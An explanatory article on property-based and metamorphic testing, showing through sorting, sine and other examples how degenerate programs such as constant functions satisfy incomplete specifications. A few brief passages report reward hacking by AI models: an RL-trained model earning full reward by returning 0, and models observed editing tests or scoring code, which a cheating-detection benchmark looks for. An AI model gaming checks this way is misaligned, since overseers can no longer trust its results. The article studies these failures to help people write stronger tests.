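# Degenerate programs that satisfy incomplete properties and metamorphic relations

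## What does a property check test, and when is it incomplete?

A property check tests whether a program's outputs obey a general rule. For example, it might check that a sorting program returns its items in ascending order, or that a route planner reports the same distance from A to B as from B to A. Most software tests compare the program's output on a chosen input with an answer the tester already has, but a property check doesn't need that answer. General rules like the two above are easy to write, and a computer can check them on thousands of inputs.

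Useless programs can satisfy properties too. For example, a sort function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property that its output is in order. A program that satisfies its stated properties while doing little or none of the intended work is a *degenerate program*. Programmers trying to write a sort seldom produce a degenerate program by accident, but an automated process that keeps whatever passes the checks, such as evolutionary search or training a language model on test results, may well produce one.

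### Why check rules instead of answers

Testers often don't know the correct output for a test input in advance. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, illustrates this with a function that reverses a list. A tester can work out the expected output for one fixed input by hand, such as [3, 2, 1] for [1, 2, 3]. But when a computer generates the lists at random, nobody has worked out the outputs beforehand. A second reversing function could predict them, but it may take as much work to write as the original and repeat its mistakes. Hughes instead checks the property that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.

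In other cases the answer exists but takes too much computation to confirm. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that each step of a proposed path follows a real link, but much harder to check that no shorter path exists. Even confirming a sort with certainty takes time on the order of n log n for n items, which is too slow for a checker that has to run faster than the program it checks.

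Some tasks, such as replying to a prompt, have no single right answer. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, examined tests for serving engines, the software that runs a language model and streams its replies to users. These tests therefore compare two runs. For example, a reply should not depend on which other users' requests the engine is handling at the same time.

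### The kinds of rule

A *property* is a rule, stated for all valid inputs, that a program's outputs must obey. An input is valid if it meets the program's precondition, the condition under which the program promises anything. For a program `f` and a rule `P` the general form is:

```
for every x: if valid(x) then P(x, f(x))
```

A *postcondition* is a property that relates one input to its own output. Hughes's examples concern a search tree, which stores values under keys much as a dictionary stores definitions under words. After inserting value `v` under key `k` into tree `t`, looking up `k` should return `v`:

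```
for all k, v, t: find(k, insert(k, v, t)) == v
```

Every correct `insert` satisfies this property, but the property is weak. Hughes points out that an `insert` that discarded the existing tree and kept only the new entry would also pass. The stronger version also looks up an arbitrary second key and requires its value to be unchanged unless the two keys are equal.

A *metamorphic relation* is a property that relates the outputs of two or more runs on related inputs. Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GENMORPH*, illustrate it with a squaring function:

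```
for all x: square(-x) == square(x)
```

To test a squaring function, the tester picks a source input, say 4, derives a follow-up input from it, here −4, and checks that the two outputs are equal. The tester doesn't need to know that the square of 4 is 16. Most relations in the literature are like this one, in that a relation between two inputs implies a relation between their outputs. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives a general definition that allows two or more inputs and describes the relation as a *necessary* property of the intended function. The intended function must satisfy the relation, but other functions may satisfy it too, because the definition doesn't require the relation to be sufficient.

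*Property-based testing* means checking a property on many automatically generated inputs:

```
repeat 100 times: x = generate(); assert P(x, f(x))
```

QuickCheck, the Haskell library that began the practice, and Hypothesis, its Python counterpart, both test a property on one hundred inputs by default. The *generator* draws the inputs, and the *oracle* accepts or rejects each result. When an input violates the property, the library shrinks it to a simpler input that also violates it, which makes the bug easier to find. People used to choose the properties and write the generators and oracles by hand. In the systems that Naziri and colleagues studied, language models do this work.

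### Programs as tables

Thinking of a program as a table that lists the output for each valid input helps show exactly what a set of properties leaves open. Two programs with the same table count as the same function, even if they compute it differently. Braquehais and Runciman (2016) adopt this view explicitly in *FitSpec*. The table leaves out speed and memory use, which would need separate checks.

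A *specification* is the set of all properties that a program must satisfy. It allows exactly the tables that satisfy all of these properties. Adding a property either shrinks the set of allowed tables or leaves it unchanged.

The set usually starts out enormous. With m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are n<sup>m</sup> tables. A function that takes one byte and returns one byte has 256 possible inputs and 256 possible outputs, so it is one of 256<sup>256</sup> tables, a number with 617 digits. A hundred known answers fix a hundred rows and leave 256<sup>156</sup> tables. Properties can shrink the set much faster because they constrain every row at once. A postcondition limits what each row can contain separately, while a metamorphic relation ties rows together, often without fixing what any of them contains.

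Braquehais and Runciman work through a case small enough to list in full. The function `not` takes a truth value and returns the opposite one. There are two inputs and two outputs, hence four tables. A natural property is that applying `not` twice gives back the original value. Here are all four candidates for a function `f`, with that property and two single known answers:

| Candidate | f(True) | f(False) | f(f(p)) = p for both p | f(True) = False | f(False) = True |
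|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not` | False | True | holds | holds | holds |
| identity (returns its input) | True | False | holds | fails | fails |
| always True | True | True | fails | fails | holds |
| always False | False | False | fails | holds | fails |

The double-negation property rules out both constant functions. If `f` always returns True, for example, then `f(f(False))` is True when it should be False. But the identity function passes, since applying it twice also returns the original value. The property in Hughes's list example is incomplete in the same way, because a "reverse" that returns its list unchanged passes all 100 random tests.

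Adding the fact that `not True` is `False` rules out the identity function and leaves one function. A known correct output for one input, added to a set of relations, is called an *anchor*. The anchor is not enough by itself either, because the always-False function also satisfies it.

Braquehais and Runciman's definitions can all be read off the table:

- A specification is *complete* if exactly one input-output function satisfies it, and *incomplete* if it admits others. Double negation with the anchor is complete. Double negation alone is incomplete.
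- Two property sets are *equivalent* if the same functions satisfy both. Double negation with f(True) = False is equivalent to double negation with f(False) = True, since both leave only `not`. The two anchors by themselves are not equivalent, because the always-False function satisfies one and the always-True function the other.
- One set *implies* another if every function that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.
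- A set is *minimal* if no smaller selection from it is equivalent to the whole. All three rules together are not minimal, because any two of them already single out `not`.

A minimal set of properties can still be incomplete. Double negation alone is minimal, because without it all four functions would pass, but it is incomplete. A complete set can also specify the wrong function. If the tester adds the mistaken anchor f(True) = True to double negation, the specification is complete, but it specifies the identity.

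Nobody can write out all the tables for functions on lists or numbers, so Braquehais and Runciman's tool, FitSpec, tests *mutants*, which are deliberately altered versions of the function. It reports any that *survive*, meaning that they pass every check.

### Three ways for a wrong program to pass

A wrong program can pass a property check because the property allows it, because the generated inputs did not trigger its fault, or because it tampered with the checker. The tests pass in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

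The degenerate programs discussed here pass because the property allows them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training runs in which one task's postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 earned the full reward. This is an example of *specification hacking*, in which a trained model earns reward by satisfying a weak specification instead of doing the intended task. The program satisfies the postcondition on every input, so the checker was correct to accept it and no input would have exposed it.

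Whether a test run misses the inputs that expose a fault depends on luck and on the generator. If a fault shows up on a fraction q of the generated inputs, N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. Hughes planted bugs in the search-tree code and counted how many tests each property needed to expose them. The highest average was more than 700 tests. If q is about 1 in 700, a default run of 100 tests misses the bug about 87% of the time, while a run of 10,000 misses it less than once in a million. For a program that the property admits, q is zero, so the program always passes, however large N is.

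More inputs help only if the generator can produce ones that reveal the bug, and a better generator often helps more than a longer run. Many bugs appear only when two randomly chosen keys are equal. Hughes notes that this will never happen in practice if keys are drawn evenly from all 64-bit integers. It happens in about 3.3% of tests with QuickCheck's usual integers and in 9.3% with a generator that draws from a narrower range. A test can also discard the inputs that would reveal a bug. Naziri and colleagues describe a test for the database PostgreSQL that discards every query the server rejects, so it cannot detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query, however many queries it tries. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues interviewed experienced users at the trading firm Jane Street. These developers reported struggling to generate inputs that they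 were convinced exercised the property, and wanted more feedback on whether their testing was effective.

A programmer can also fit a program to inputs they have seen, for example by storing the expected answers to a fixed list of tests. This is also a case of missed inputs, since a fresh input exposes it. According to *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), one advantage of property-based testing is that the samples do not exist until the test runs, so nobody can fit an implementation to them. Generating samples this way does prevent such fitting, but it cannot expose a wrong program that obeys the tested rule on every input.

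Tampering is a different problem, because the program's table hardly matters once the checker no longer checks it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that evaluators at the research organisation METR saw AI models raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents the opportunity to cheat, looks for edited test files directly and uses held-out tests as a separate measure. The remedy is to put the checker out of the program's reach, or to detect and punish interference. This does not fix an incomplete property either, because the program that returned 0 did not alter the tests or the checker.

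### When several answers are acceptable

A specification can be incomplete without being faulty. A network may contain several shortest paths of equal length, and a program that returns any of them is correct. If three queries each have two tied shortest paths, a user should accept any of eight different tables. A specification that allowed only one of these tables would reject correct programs.

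For a network whose links run both ways, Chen and colleagues swap the two endpoints and require only the same shortest distance, noting that the "path may not be the same". Hughes made a similar allowance after first requiring that inserting two different keys in either order produce identical trees. Correct code failed that test because the two orders gave trees with the same contents but different shapes, so Hughes changed the rule to compare only the contents.

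A specification is too weak if it admits unacceptable functions and too strict if it excludes acceptable ones. It should be complete when exactly one function is acceptable. When several are, the tester can often still define a single correct result by comparing only the properties of the output that matter, such as the length of a path rather than the path itself, or the contents of a tree rather than its shape.

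The same rule can be loose both on purpose and by accident. The relation that swaps the endpoints and compares the distances rightly lets a program choose among tied paths, but it also accepts a program that reports a distance of zero between every pair of points. Chen and colleagues also give a relation that splits the path at an intermediate point and requires the two partial distances to add up to the whole. The same program passes this check too, because all three distances are zero.

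## Why can a sort that returns an empty list pass, and what rules it out?

A sort that always returns an empty list passes the order check because a list with no items has none out of order. Adding properties can rule this program out, but other wrong programs still pass the obvious additions, and it takes several attempts to find a set that only a correct sort satisfies.

Scott Wlaschin, who writes tutorials on the programming language F#, imagines a lazy and often malicious programmer in *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (F# for Fun and Profit, 2014). This programmer writes whatever code will pass the tests. Given a test that 1 + 2 is 3, the programmer writes an `add` function that returns 3 for those two inputs and 0 for all others. Random inputs would expose this function as wrong, so the programmer looks for wrong programs that satisfy the tested properties on every input.

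### From ordered output to equal counts

In F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, the first postcondition for sorting is that each item in the output is no larger than the one after it:

```
for all xs: ordered(sort(xs))
```

The malicious programmer writes a sort that returns an empty list, and it passes 100 tests. Wlaschin grants that anyone who released such a sort would notice at once. But an automated process may not have anyone watching. GenProg, a program-repair system based on evolutionary search, once "repaired" a faulty sort by making it return an empty list.

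The next attempt also requires the output to be as long as the input. This rules out the empty list, but the programmer now fills the output with copies of the first item, so [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 3, 3]. The output has the right length and counts as sorted because all its items are equal.

That program throws away most of the input, so a natural third requirement is that a value occurs in the output if and only if it occurs in the input. Braquehais and Runciman gave FitSpec a set of five properties for sorting that included order, length and this membership requirement. Three of 4,000 mutants survived. The simplest of them sorts every list correctly except [0, 0, 1], for which it returns [0, 1, 1]. This output is in order, has three items and contains both 0 and 1, but it has lost a 0 and gained a 1.

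The mutant is wrong on only one input, but the same gap allows programs that are wrong on many more. One such program removes all duplicates, sorts what remains and then repeats the largest item until the length is right. Without the length requirement, it can skip the last step. *Case Study*, a tutorial for F*, a programming language with built-in proof checking, proves a quicksort correct against a specification that requires only order and membership. It calls this specification "intentionally a bit weak", since a sort could keep only one of several identical items. A specification can also be too weak when the program is meant to remove duplicates. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a sort-and-deduplicate task whose specification is satisfied by the empty list.

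The property that closes the gap requires every value to occur equally often in the input and the output:

```
for all x, xs: count(x, sort(xs)) == count(x, xs)
```

Two lists with equal counts of every value are *permutations*, or rearrangements, of each other. They have the same length, because the counts add up to the length, and the same members, because a value is a member when its count is above zero. Braquehais and Runciman could therefore drop the length and membership properties and keep only order and counts.

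The following table compares six programs. The second column gives each program's output for the input [2, 1, 1], and the other columns show whether the program satisfies each property on all inputs.

| Program | Output for [2, 1, 1] | Ordered | Same length | Same members | Same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns an empty list | [] | yes | no | no | no |
| repeats the first item | [2, 2, 2] | yes | yes | no | no |
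| sorts and drops duplicates | [1, 2] | yes | no | yes | no |
| sorts, drops duplicates, repeats the largest item | [1, 2, 2] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| returns its input | [2, 1, 1] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| correct sort | [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Returning the input unchanged satisfies everything except order, so the counts are not enough by themselves either.

### How many outputs each property leaves

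For a small input, we can count the outputs that each set of properties allows. If the input is [1, 1, 2] and the possible outputs are all lists of at most three items, each 1, 2 or 3, there are 40 possible outputs.

| Properties | Outputs allowed for [1, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| ordered | 20 |
| ordered, same length | 10 |
| ordered, same length, same members | 2 |
| ordered, same counts | 1 |

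The 20 ordered lists are the empty list, three lists of one item, six of two items and ten of three items. Only [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] have both the right length and the right members, and only the first has the right number of each.

The number of wrong outputs that incomplete properties allow grows quickly with the size of the problem. For a list of ten bytes, checking only order and length allows about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> outputs. Also checking that the output has the same distinct values as the input rules out most of these, and how many remain depends on the duplicates. If an input has n items and d distinct values, the number of outputs that pass all three checks is the binomial coefficient C(n − 1, d − 1). This is 126 for ten items with five distinct values, and 1 for ten items that are all different.

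When the input has no duplicates, checking membership and length is equivalent to comparing counts. The generator therefore has to produce duplicates, just as Hughes's had to produce equal keys. Otherwise, a program that mishandles duplicates will pass even the equal-counts property.

### Why order and counts fix the output

The count of 1 in the last row of the table holds for every input, as long as equal items are indistinguishable, as numbers are. To prove it, suppose two lists `y` and `z` are both in ascending order and both permutations of the same input. They have the same length, so if they are not identical, there is a first position `i` at which they differ. Let `y` be the list with the smaller item there, so that `y[i] < z[i]`.

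1. The two lists agree before position `i` and have equal counts overall, so they also have equal counts from position `i` onward.
2. The value `y[i]` must therefore occur somewhere in `z` at position `i` or later.
3. But `z` is in ascending order, so every item there is at least `z[i]`, which is larger than `y[i]`. This is a contradiction.

The two lists must therefore be identical. At least one ordered permutation always exists, because repeatedly taking the smallest remaining item produces one. So order and equal counts together completely specify sorting.

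Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, make this kind of proof compulsory. In their programming language, people write only specifications, and a language model writes the code. For each function, the model must also prove that any two outputs that satisfy the specification for the same input are equal:

```
for all x, o1, o2:
  if valid(x) and spec(x, o1) and spec(x, o2) then o1 == o2
```

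One proof must show that any two acceptable outputs for the same input are equal, and a second must show that every valid input has at least one acceptable output. The specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. If it required only order, the first proof would fail, because [] and [1] are both in order but are not equal.

### Records with equal keys

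The uniqueness proof assumes that if two items differ, one is smaller. This is true of numbers, but programs often sort records by a *key*, such as emails by sender, and two different emails can have the same sender. Neither email is then smaller, so order and equal counts no longer determine which should come first.

Henglein (2008), in *What is a Sorting Function?*, illustrates this with the list "foo", "bar", "foo". Sorting it alphabetically gives "bar", "foo", "foo", and nobody can tell from the output whether the two copies of "foo" have changed places. Attaching each word's original position makes the difference visible. If the items are ("foo", 1), ("bar", 2) and ("foo", 3), a sort that compares only the words may return either of two lists:

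- ("bar", 2), ("foo", 1), ("foo", 3)
- ("bar", 2), ("foo", 3), ("foo", 1)

Both lists are permutations of the input, and both are in order. A *stable* sort keeps records with equal keys in their input order, so it must return the first list. Without this condition, a sort by sender could return ten emails from one sender in any of 3,628,800 orders.

The stability condition makes the output unique again. A stable sort gives the same result as sorting records by key and breaking ties by original position. No two records tie under that ordering, so the uniqueness proof applies.

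Stability matters when a later step relies on the order that an earlier step produced. Henglein gives the example of sorting emails by date and then by sender. Each sender's emails are sure to stay in date order only if the second sort is stable. Radix sort, which sorts numbers one digit at a time starting from the last, also needs stability to be correct. Sorting 21, 13 and 11 by their last digit gives 21, 11, 13. A stable sort by first digit then gives 11, 13, 21, but an unstable one could put 13 before 11.

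If nothing depends on the order of records with equal keys, a test that requires stability would reject acceptable sorts. In that case the tester can check the order of the keys alone, but the permutation check should still count whole records. Otherwise a program could pass by rearranging the keys and leaving the rest of each record where it was, like someone who sorts a single column of a spreadsheet.

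### The cost of checking for a permutation

Wlaschin's first permutation check generated every permutation of the input and searched them for the output. A list of ten items has 3,628,800 permutations and a list of twenty has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the test appeared to hang.

Wlaschin takes each item of the input in turn and removes one matching item from the output. The lists are permutations of each other if every input item has a match and nothing is left over. For ten items this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 comparisons. Sorting both lists and comparing the results would be much faster, but it requires a sort that the tester already trusts.

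Counting is even faster for long lists. The checker adds one to a value's tally each time it appears in the input, then subtracts one each time it appears in the output. Every tally should end at zero. If the tallies are in a hash table, which finds an entry in roughly constant time, the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. Confirming a sort takes n log n time only for checkers that have to compare items with one another.

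### The half that people leave out

People who specify sorting often forget the permutation condition, though rarely the order condition. Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976) includes a joint paper with Lawrence Yelowitz on errors in published examples of careful programming. Several of these examples, from four works published between 1969 and 1975, concern sorting and searching. Their specifications of sorting often required only that the final array be in order. The array's fixed size rules out returning an empty list, but a program that sets every element to 0 satisfies such a specification. A slide from a University of Washington programming course, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a similar example, a program that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array.

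Gerhart and Yelowitz explain that the permutation condition is messy to state and prove. Authors often relied on the simpler argument that if a program changes an array only by swapping two elements at a time, the result must be a permutation. Tony Hoare used this argument in his 1971 proof of Find, an algorithm that puts into one chosen position of an array the element that would be there if the array were sorted. Filliâtre (2001) recounts in *Formal Proof of a Program* that Hoare proved the ordering step by step but argued separately and informally, from the swaps, that the elements were preserved. Filliâtre later formalised the swap argument in the proof assistant Coq and found it straightforward after defining a permutation as any result of a series of swaps.

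The swap argument is sound, but it depends on reading the code. A property check uses only inputs and outputs, so it needs an explicit permutation condition. Gerhart and Yelowitz see nothing wrong with proving order and permutation separately, as long as the author states that order is only part of the specification. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), for example, defines correctness as both conditions together and proves each in turn.

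Replacing the permutation condition with a simpler one can also let incorrect programs pass. Gerhart and Yelowitz list three facts that proofs commonly use: every array is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. All three remain true if "is a permutation of" is replaced by "has the same sum as", but having the same sum is a much weaker condition. A program could replace every element in an array of real numbers with their average, and the output would be in order with the right length and the right sum.

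The same omission occurs outside sorting. A magic square is a grid of the numbers from 1 to N<sup>2</sup> in which every row, every column and both main diagonals have the same sum. Gerhart had published a proof of a magic-square program whose specification required the equal sums but not the numbers from 1 to N<sup>2</sup>. Gerhart and Yelowitz learned of the error through a story about a professor who set the task with the same incomplete requirements. One student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros, and the professor had to concede that it met the requirements.

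Specifications for variants of sorting need the permutation condition too. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task that sorts only the items at every third position and leaves the others alone. The specification requires the whole output to be a permutation of the input. Without that requirement, a program could pass by filling every third position with zeros.

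### Comparing two runs of the sort

Before turning to postconditions, Wlaschin tried to specify sorting with metamorphic relations. The first was that adding 1 to every item and then sorting should give the same result as sorting and then adding 1 to every item. A correct sort satisfies this relation, but so does a program that returns its input unchanged, because the relation doesn't require the items to be reordered.

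The second relation appends the smallest possible integer to the list and requires the sorted result to be that integer followed by the sorted original list. A program that returns its input unchanged now fails. The malicious programmer responds with a program that moves the last item to the front if it is the smallest integer and otherwise leaves the list alone. This program passes 100 random tests. It fails on lists that already end with the smallest integer, but a random generator rarely produces one. The programmer could fix this failure by moving every copy of the smallest integer at the end of the list to the front. The revised program satisfies the relation on all inputs but still leaves [2, 1] unsorted.

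Wlaschin's third relation uses no special value that a program could recognise. Negating numbers reverses their order, so sorting the negated list should give the same result as sorting the original, negating it and reversing it. For [1, 3, 2], both routes give [−3, −2, −1]. This relation catches the program that returns its input and the one that looks for the smallest integer, but the program that returns an empty list passes, because the relation requires only that the two results match, and both are empty. A metamorphic relation can rule out that program if it specifies where each additional item must go, as an insertion law for sorting does.

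## Why do constant functions satisfy so many metamorphic relations?

A *constant function*, such as a sorting function that always returns an empty list, returns the same output for every input. Most metamorphic relations compare a program's outputs with one another, and a constant function's outputs are always equal. With a short calculation, a tester can find which constants satisfy a relation before running any tests.

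### Two quick tests

Many relations combine a change to the input, `T`, with a rule, `S`, for how the output should change in response:

```
for all x: f(T(x)) == S(f(x))
```

*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for ocean simulation programs. In the squaring relation, square(−x) = square(x), `T` negates the input and `S` leaves the output unchanged.

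Suppose `f` returns `c` for every input. The relation `f(T(x)) = S(f(x))` then reduces to `c = S(c)`, so `f` passes exactly when `S` leaves `c` unchanged. The choice of `T` doesn't matter because `f` ignores its input, so even an elaborate change to the input can't expose such a constant.

The identity function returns its input, so the left side becomes `T(x)` and the right side becomes `S(x)`. The identity therefore passes exactly when `T(x) = S(x)` for every valid `x`.

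A relation is a pure *invariance* if `S` is the identity, so the output must stay the same when the input is transformed. Then `S(c) = c` for every `c`, so every constant function passes. For the same reason, a neural network trained only to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image can collapse to a constant function.

Hiremath and colleagues' example program calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface from the sea level at each point of a grid. Mirroring the grid or swapping its axes should leave the energy unchanged, and so should shifting the grid cyclically, so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. The cyclic shifts exposed a real fault in how one version of the program handled the edges. But a program that reported the same energy for every ocean would pass all these checks. Doubling the sea level everywhere is a more demanding test, because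 it doubles the water's speed and so quadruples the energy. Here S(y) = 4y, so the only constant that passes is zero.

Hiremath and colleagues also search automatically for new invariances, which are input changes that leave a program's output unchanged. For a constant program, every input change meets this condition.

The same substitution works for relations that don't fit the form above. Chen and colleagues' relation for splitting a path at an intermediate point becomes c = c + c when the distance is always c, so zero is the only constant that passes. F# for Fun and Profit first requires that an `add` function give the same result regardless of the order of two numbers or the grouping of three. Any constant function satisfies both properties, including one that always returns zero. The tutorial then adds x + 0 = x, which excludes every constant because the output must depend on `x`.

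### Inequalities

Some relations specify only whether the output should go up or down. A constant function returns the same value `c` both times, so it always satisfies a relation that requires the second output to be at least as large as the first (c ≥ c), but never one that requires it to be strictly larger (c > c).

Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations*, used six general-purpose relations for functions that take a list of numbers:

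| Change to the list | Required change in the output |
|---|---|
| rearrange the numbers | none |
| add a positive constant to each number | larger or the same |
| multiply each number by a positive constant | larger or the same |
| take the inverse of each number | smaller or the same |
| insert a new number | larger or the same |
| remove a number | smaller or the same |

All six relations allow the output to stay the same, so every constant function satisfies all of them, but most useful functions don't. Duque-Torres and colleagues applied the relations to 25 functions that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, and according to those labels only nine satisfy all six. An average, for example, doesn't, because it can fall when a number is added to the list. A tester who ranked programs by how many of these relations they satisfied would therefore rank a constant function above a correct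 average.

A correct program can also behave like a constant function if the test inputs are too similar. One of the 25 functions counts the zeros in a list. Three of the six relations are labelled as not always holding for it, but it passed all six in every run when the inputs were whole numbers from 1 to 50. Those lists contain no zeros, so the function always returned 0. When Duque-Torres and colleagues used whole numbers from −15 to 15, which include zero, the relation that adds a constant to each number failed in 16% of runs. Two functions that check for positive and for non-negative numbers also passed every relation on the all-positive inputs, where their answers never change. These passes show only that the functions are constant on the inputs tested, but Duque-Torres and colleagues attributed such disagreements between labels and results to errors in the labels.

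Strict inequalities exclude constant functions, though other wrong programs can still pass. *MTGP* (2023), which uses metamorphic relations to guide the evolution of programs, includes the task of counting the odd numbers in a list. Its first relation appends 2, 4 and 6 one or more times and requires the count to stay the same, which every constant function satisfies. The second appends 1, 3 and 5 instead and requires the count to rise, which no constant function satisfies. But a program that counts only the 1s satisfies both relations, even though it returns 0 instead of 2 for the list [7, 9].

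A strict inequality can also reject a correct program. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a program that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 9. One relation multiplied both numbers by a constant greater than 1 and required the sum to increase. Correct addition broke this relation in the 1% of cases where both numbers were 0. Weakening the requirement to "larger or the same" would let correct addition pass, but every constant function would pass too. It is better to keep the strict inequality and exclude inputs where both numbers are 0.

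### Relations for sorting

The two tests explain the results of Wlaschin's attempts to specify sorting by comparing two runs. The table adds a fourth natural relation, that rearranging the input shouldn't change the output.

| `T`: change to the input | `S`: change to the output | Constants that pass | Does the identity pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 to each item | add 1 to each item | the empty list | yes |
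| append the smallest integer | put the smallest integer in front | none | no |
| negate each item | negate each item, then reverse | the empty list, [0], [−1, 1] and others | no |
| rearrange the items | none | every list | no |

In the first row, `T` and `S` are the same, so the program that returns its input passes. The program that returns an empty list also passes, because adding 1 to each item of an empty list leaves it empty. In the second row, `S` makes the list one item longer. No list equals a longer version of itself, so no constant function passes.

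In the third row, `T` and `S` differ by a reversal. For the list [1, 3, 2], `T` gives [−1, −3, −2] and `S` gives [−2, −3, −1], so the identity function fails. A constant function passes if and only if its output stays the same when negated and reversed. The empty list meets this condition. So does [−1, 1], which becomes [1, −1] after negation and [−1, 1] again after reversal, so a "sort" that returned [−1, 1] for every input would pass.

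The negation relation also accepts a program that sorts in descending order. Here are both sides for [1, 3, 2]:

1. Negating the list gives [−1, −3, −2], and sorting that in descending order gives [−1, −2, −3].
2. Sorting the original in descending order gives [3, 2, 1]. Negating this gives [−3, −2, −1], and reversing it gives [−1, −2, −3].

The two sides agree for every list because negation turns a descending list into an ascending one, and reversal makes it descending again. The relation requires the program to treat the two directions consistently, but it doesn't specify which one to use. The relation in the second row specifies the direction because it requires the smallest integer to come first.

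### Relations for sine

The sine function is a common example in metamorphic testing because its outputs are hard to calculate by hand but obey many simple rules. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, call one of these, f(π − x) = f(x), a classical example. The angles are in radians, so π is 180 degrees. The following table applies the constant test to this relation and two others:

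| Relation | `S(y)` | Constants that pass |
|---|---|---|
| f(π − x) = f(x) | y | all |
| f(−x) = −f(x) | −y | 0 |
| f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)<sup>3</sup> | 3y − 4y<sup>3</sup> | 0, √½ and −√½ |

The first relation is an invariance, so every constant function satisfies it. A constant function with value c satisfies the second only if c = −c, which means c is zero. The identity function also satisfies the second relation, because `T` and `S` both negate, but it doesn't satisfy the first.

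The third relation is the triple-angle formula. A constant c satisfies it if c = 3c − 4c<sup>3</sup>, which simplifies to 4c<sup>3</sup> = 2c. The solutions are 0 and ±√½, about ±0.707. The second relation already excludes the two nonzero solutions, but zero satisfies all three relations. The sine of a right angle is 1, so adding the anchor f(π/2) = 1 excludes zero and leaves no constants.

Adding more relations is less reliable than adding an anchor. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations for sine that ChatGPT proposed. They include the first two relations in the table, along with f(x + π) = −f(x) and f(x + 2π) = f(x). But the last two follow from the first two:

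```
f(x + π)  = f(π − (−x)) = f(−x) = −f(x)
f(x + 2π) = −f(x + π)   = f(x)
```

Every function that satisfies the first two relations therefore satisfies all four. The extra relations may help a test run reveal a fault sooner, but they don't exclude any more functions.

ChatGPT also proposed the double-angle formula, f(2x) = 2f(x)cos(x), which the zero function satisfies even if the tester has a trusted cosine function. The half-angle formula, f(x/2) = ±√((1 − cos x)/2), does exclude the zero function. It compares the output with a number calculated independently, so it determines the absolute value of every output but not its sign.

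Even a varied set of relations can admit a program that does no calculation. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* uses the example of a program that takes an angle and returns either its sine or its cosine, as the user chooses. It gives five relations:

- Adding 360 degrees to the angle doesn't change the result.
- Negating the angle changes the sign of the sine.
- The cosine of any angle from 90 to 270 degrees is at most the sine of any angle from 0 to 180 degrees.
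- From 0 to 180 degrees, the cosine never rises, and it stays between −1 and 1.
- The squares of the sine and cosine of the same angle add up to 1.

A program that returns 0 for every sine and −1 for every cosine satisfies all five relations. It needs two different constants because the second relation requires a constant sine to be 0, and the last then requires the cosine to be 1 or −1. Checking one known value, such as cos 0 = 1, would expose the error.

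Rounding also allows more constant functions to pass. Computers calculate sines approximately, so a test has to accept small differences between the two sides of a relation. If it accepts differences of up to 0.001, then every constant between −0.0005 and 0.0005 satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), not just zero. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) calls this "coincidental satisfaction", when an altered program behaves differently from the original but still satisfies every relation within the tolerance.

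Excluding the constants doesn't leave only the sine. The function sin(5x) satisfies all three relations in the table and the anchor:

1. f(π − x) = sin(5π − 5x) = sin(5x), because the sine of an odd multiple of π minus an angle equals the sine of the angle.
2. f(−x) = sin(−5x) = −sin(5x).
3. The triple-angle formula holds for every angle, including 5x, so sin(15x) = 3 sin(5x) − 4 sin<sup>3</sup>(5x).
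4. f(π/2) = sin(5π/2) = 1, because 5π/2 is a right angle plus one full turn.

A program that computes sin(5x) passes all four checks but is wrong for almost every angle. At 18 degrees it returns 1, while the sine is about 0.31. The program isn't degenerate, because it does as much computation as one that computes the sine. The functions sin(9x), sin(13x) and −sin(3x) also pass all four checks.

These functions all rise or fall faster than the sine does near zero. A bound on the slope excludes them:

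```
for all x, y: |f(x) − f(y)| <= |x − y|
```

The sine satisfies this bound because its slope always lies between -1 and 1. But sin(5x) violates it, rising from 0 to about 0.48 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, nearly five times as much as the bound allows. The bound is weak by itself, since every constant function and the identity satisfy it. Together with the other four checks, it excludes every function of the form sin(kx) except the sine itself, but a wrong function of some other form might still pass all five.

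### What an invariance leaves open

Const
 functions are only a small part of the functions that satisfy an invariance. A function that counts the 1s in a string of ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs and 11 possible outputs, from 0 to 10. If no properties are required, there are 11<sup>1024</sup> possible functions, a number with 1,067 digits.

The order of the bits doesn't affect the count, so a natural relation is that rearranging the bits leaves the output unchanged. Two strings can be rearranged into each other exactly when they contain the same number of 1s, so the relation divides the inputs into 11 groups, one for each count from 0 to 10. The largest group has 252 strings, each with five 1s. A function that satisfies the relation must return the same value for every string in a group, but that value can be anything from 0 to 10.

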